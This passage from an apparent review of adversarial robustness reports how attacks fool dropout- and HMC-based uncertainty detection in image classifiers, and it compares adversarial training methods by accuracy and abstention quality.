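| Clothing | MC dropout | 28.9% | 77.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 19.7% | 77.5% | 15.3% |

All the methods handled unaltered OOD images well. After the attack, dropout did far worse than random rejection because it gave most of the altered images lower uncertainty than the familiar ones. A threshold calibrated on familiar images would have kept its false-alarm rate in the OOD test, since the attack didn't alter the familiar images, but would have missed most of the altered OOD images. The attacker did not always need to target the uncertainty, since an attack aimed only at the label reduced dropout's average on digits to 24.6 percent.

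Feng and colleagues conclude that every method failed, but HMC was clearly more robust than the others. Its average for altered digits was above the level of random rejection, and its averages in the other attacked tests were only slightly below that level. Better sampling therefore seems to give some protection, as Smith and Gal had expected, but not enough to rely on. The HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, so the result may not hold for larger networks. The attacks on digits could also change every pixel by up to 30 percent of its range, and Feng and colleagues leave open how well detection would work against smaller changes.

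### Recent claims and defenses

Researchers still draw optimistic conclusions from tests in which the attacker ignores the detector. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that dropout uncertainty rose sharply when three standard attacks altered photographs of faces, and calls it a reliable way to flag unusual inputs. Those attacks are designed only to change the label. Feinman and colleagues had similar success in 2017, but within months an attacker who took their detector into account defeated it.

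The main defense for ordinary classifiers is adversarial training, which includes altered inputs in training. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) applies it to variational networks, and one version uses a mixture of attack types to represent a more varied opponent. Its tests include attacks on the predicted label and an attack that raises predictive entropy, which an adversary could use to trigger needless abstention.

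Training a classifier to resist attacks that cause wrong labels can make abstention worse. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many adversarial training methods on clean, attacked and corrupted images. Several methods raised accuracy under attack but made uncertainty worse at separating errors from correct answers. Suppose one classifier labels 40 of 100 attacked images correctly and flags 55 of its 60 errors, while another labels 50 correctly but flags only 20 of its 50 errors. If neither flags a correct answer, the second is more accurate overall, but 30 of its 80 accepted answers are wrong, compared with 5 of 45 for the first.

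Sournac and colleagues propose a training method that penalizes changes in both the predicted probabilities and the network's confidence when an attacker alters the input. In their tests, it balanced accuracy and uncertainty under attack better than earlier methods. The network needs only one pass per input because it directly outputs a distribution over class probabilities instead of sampling its weights.
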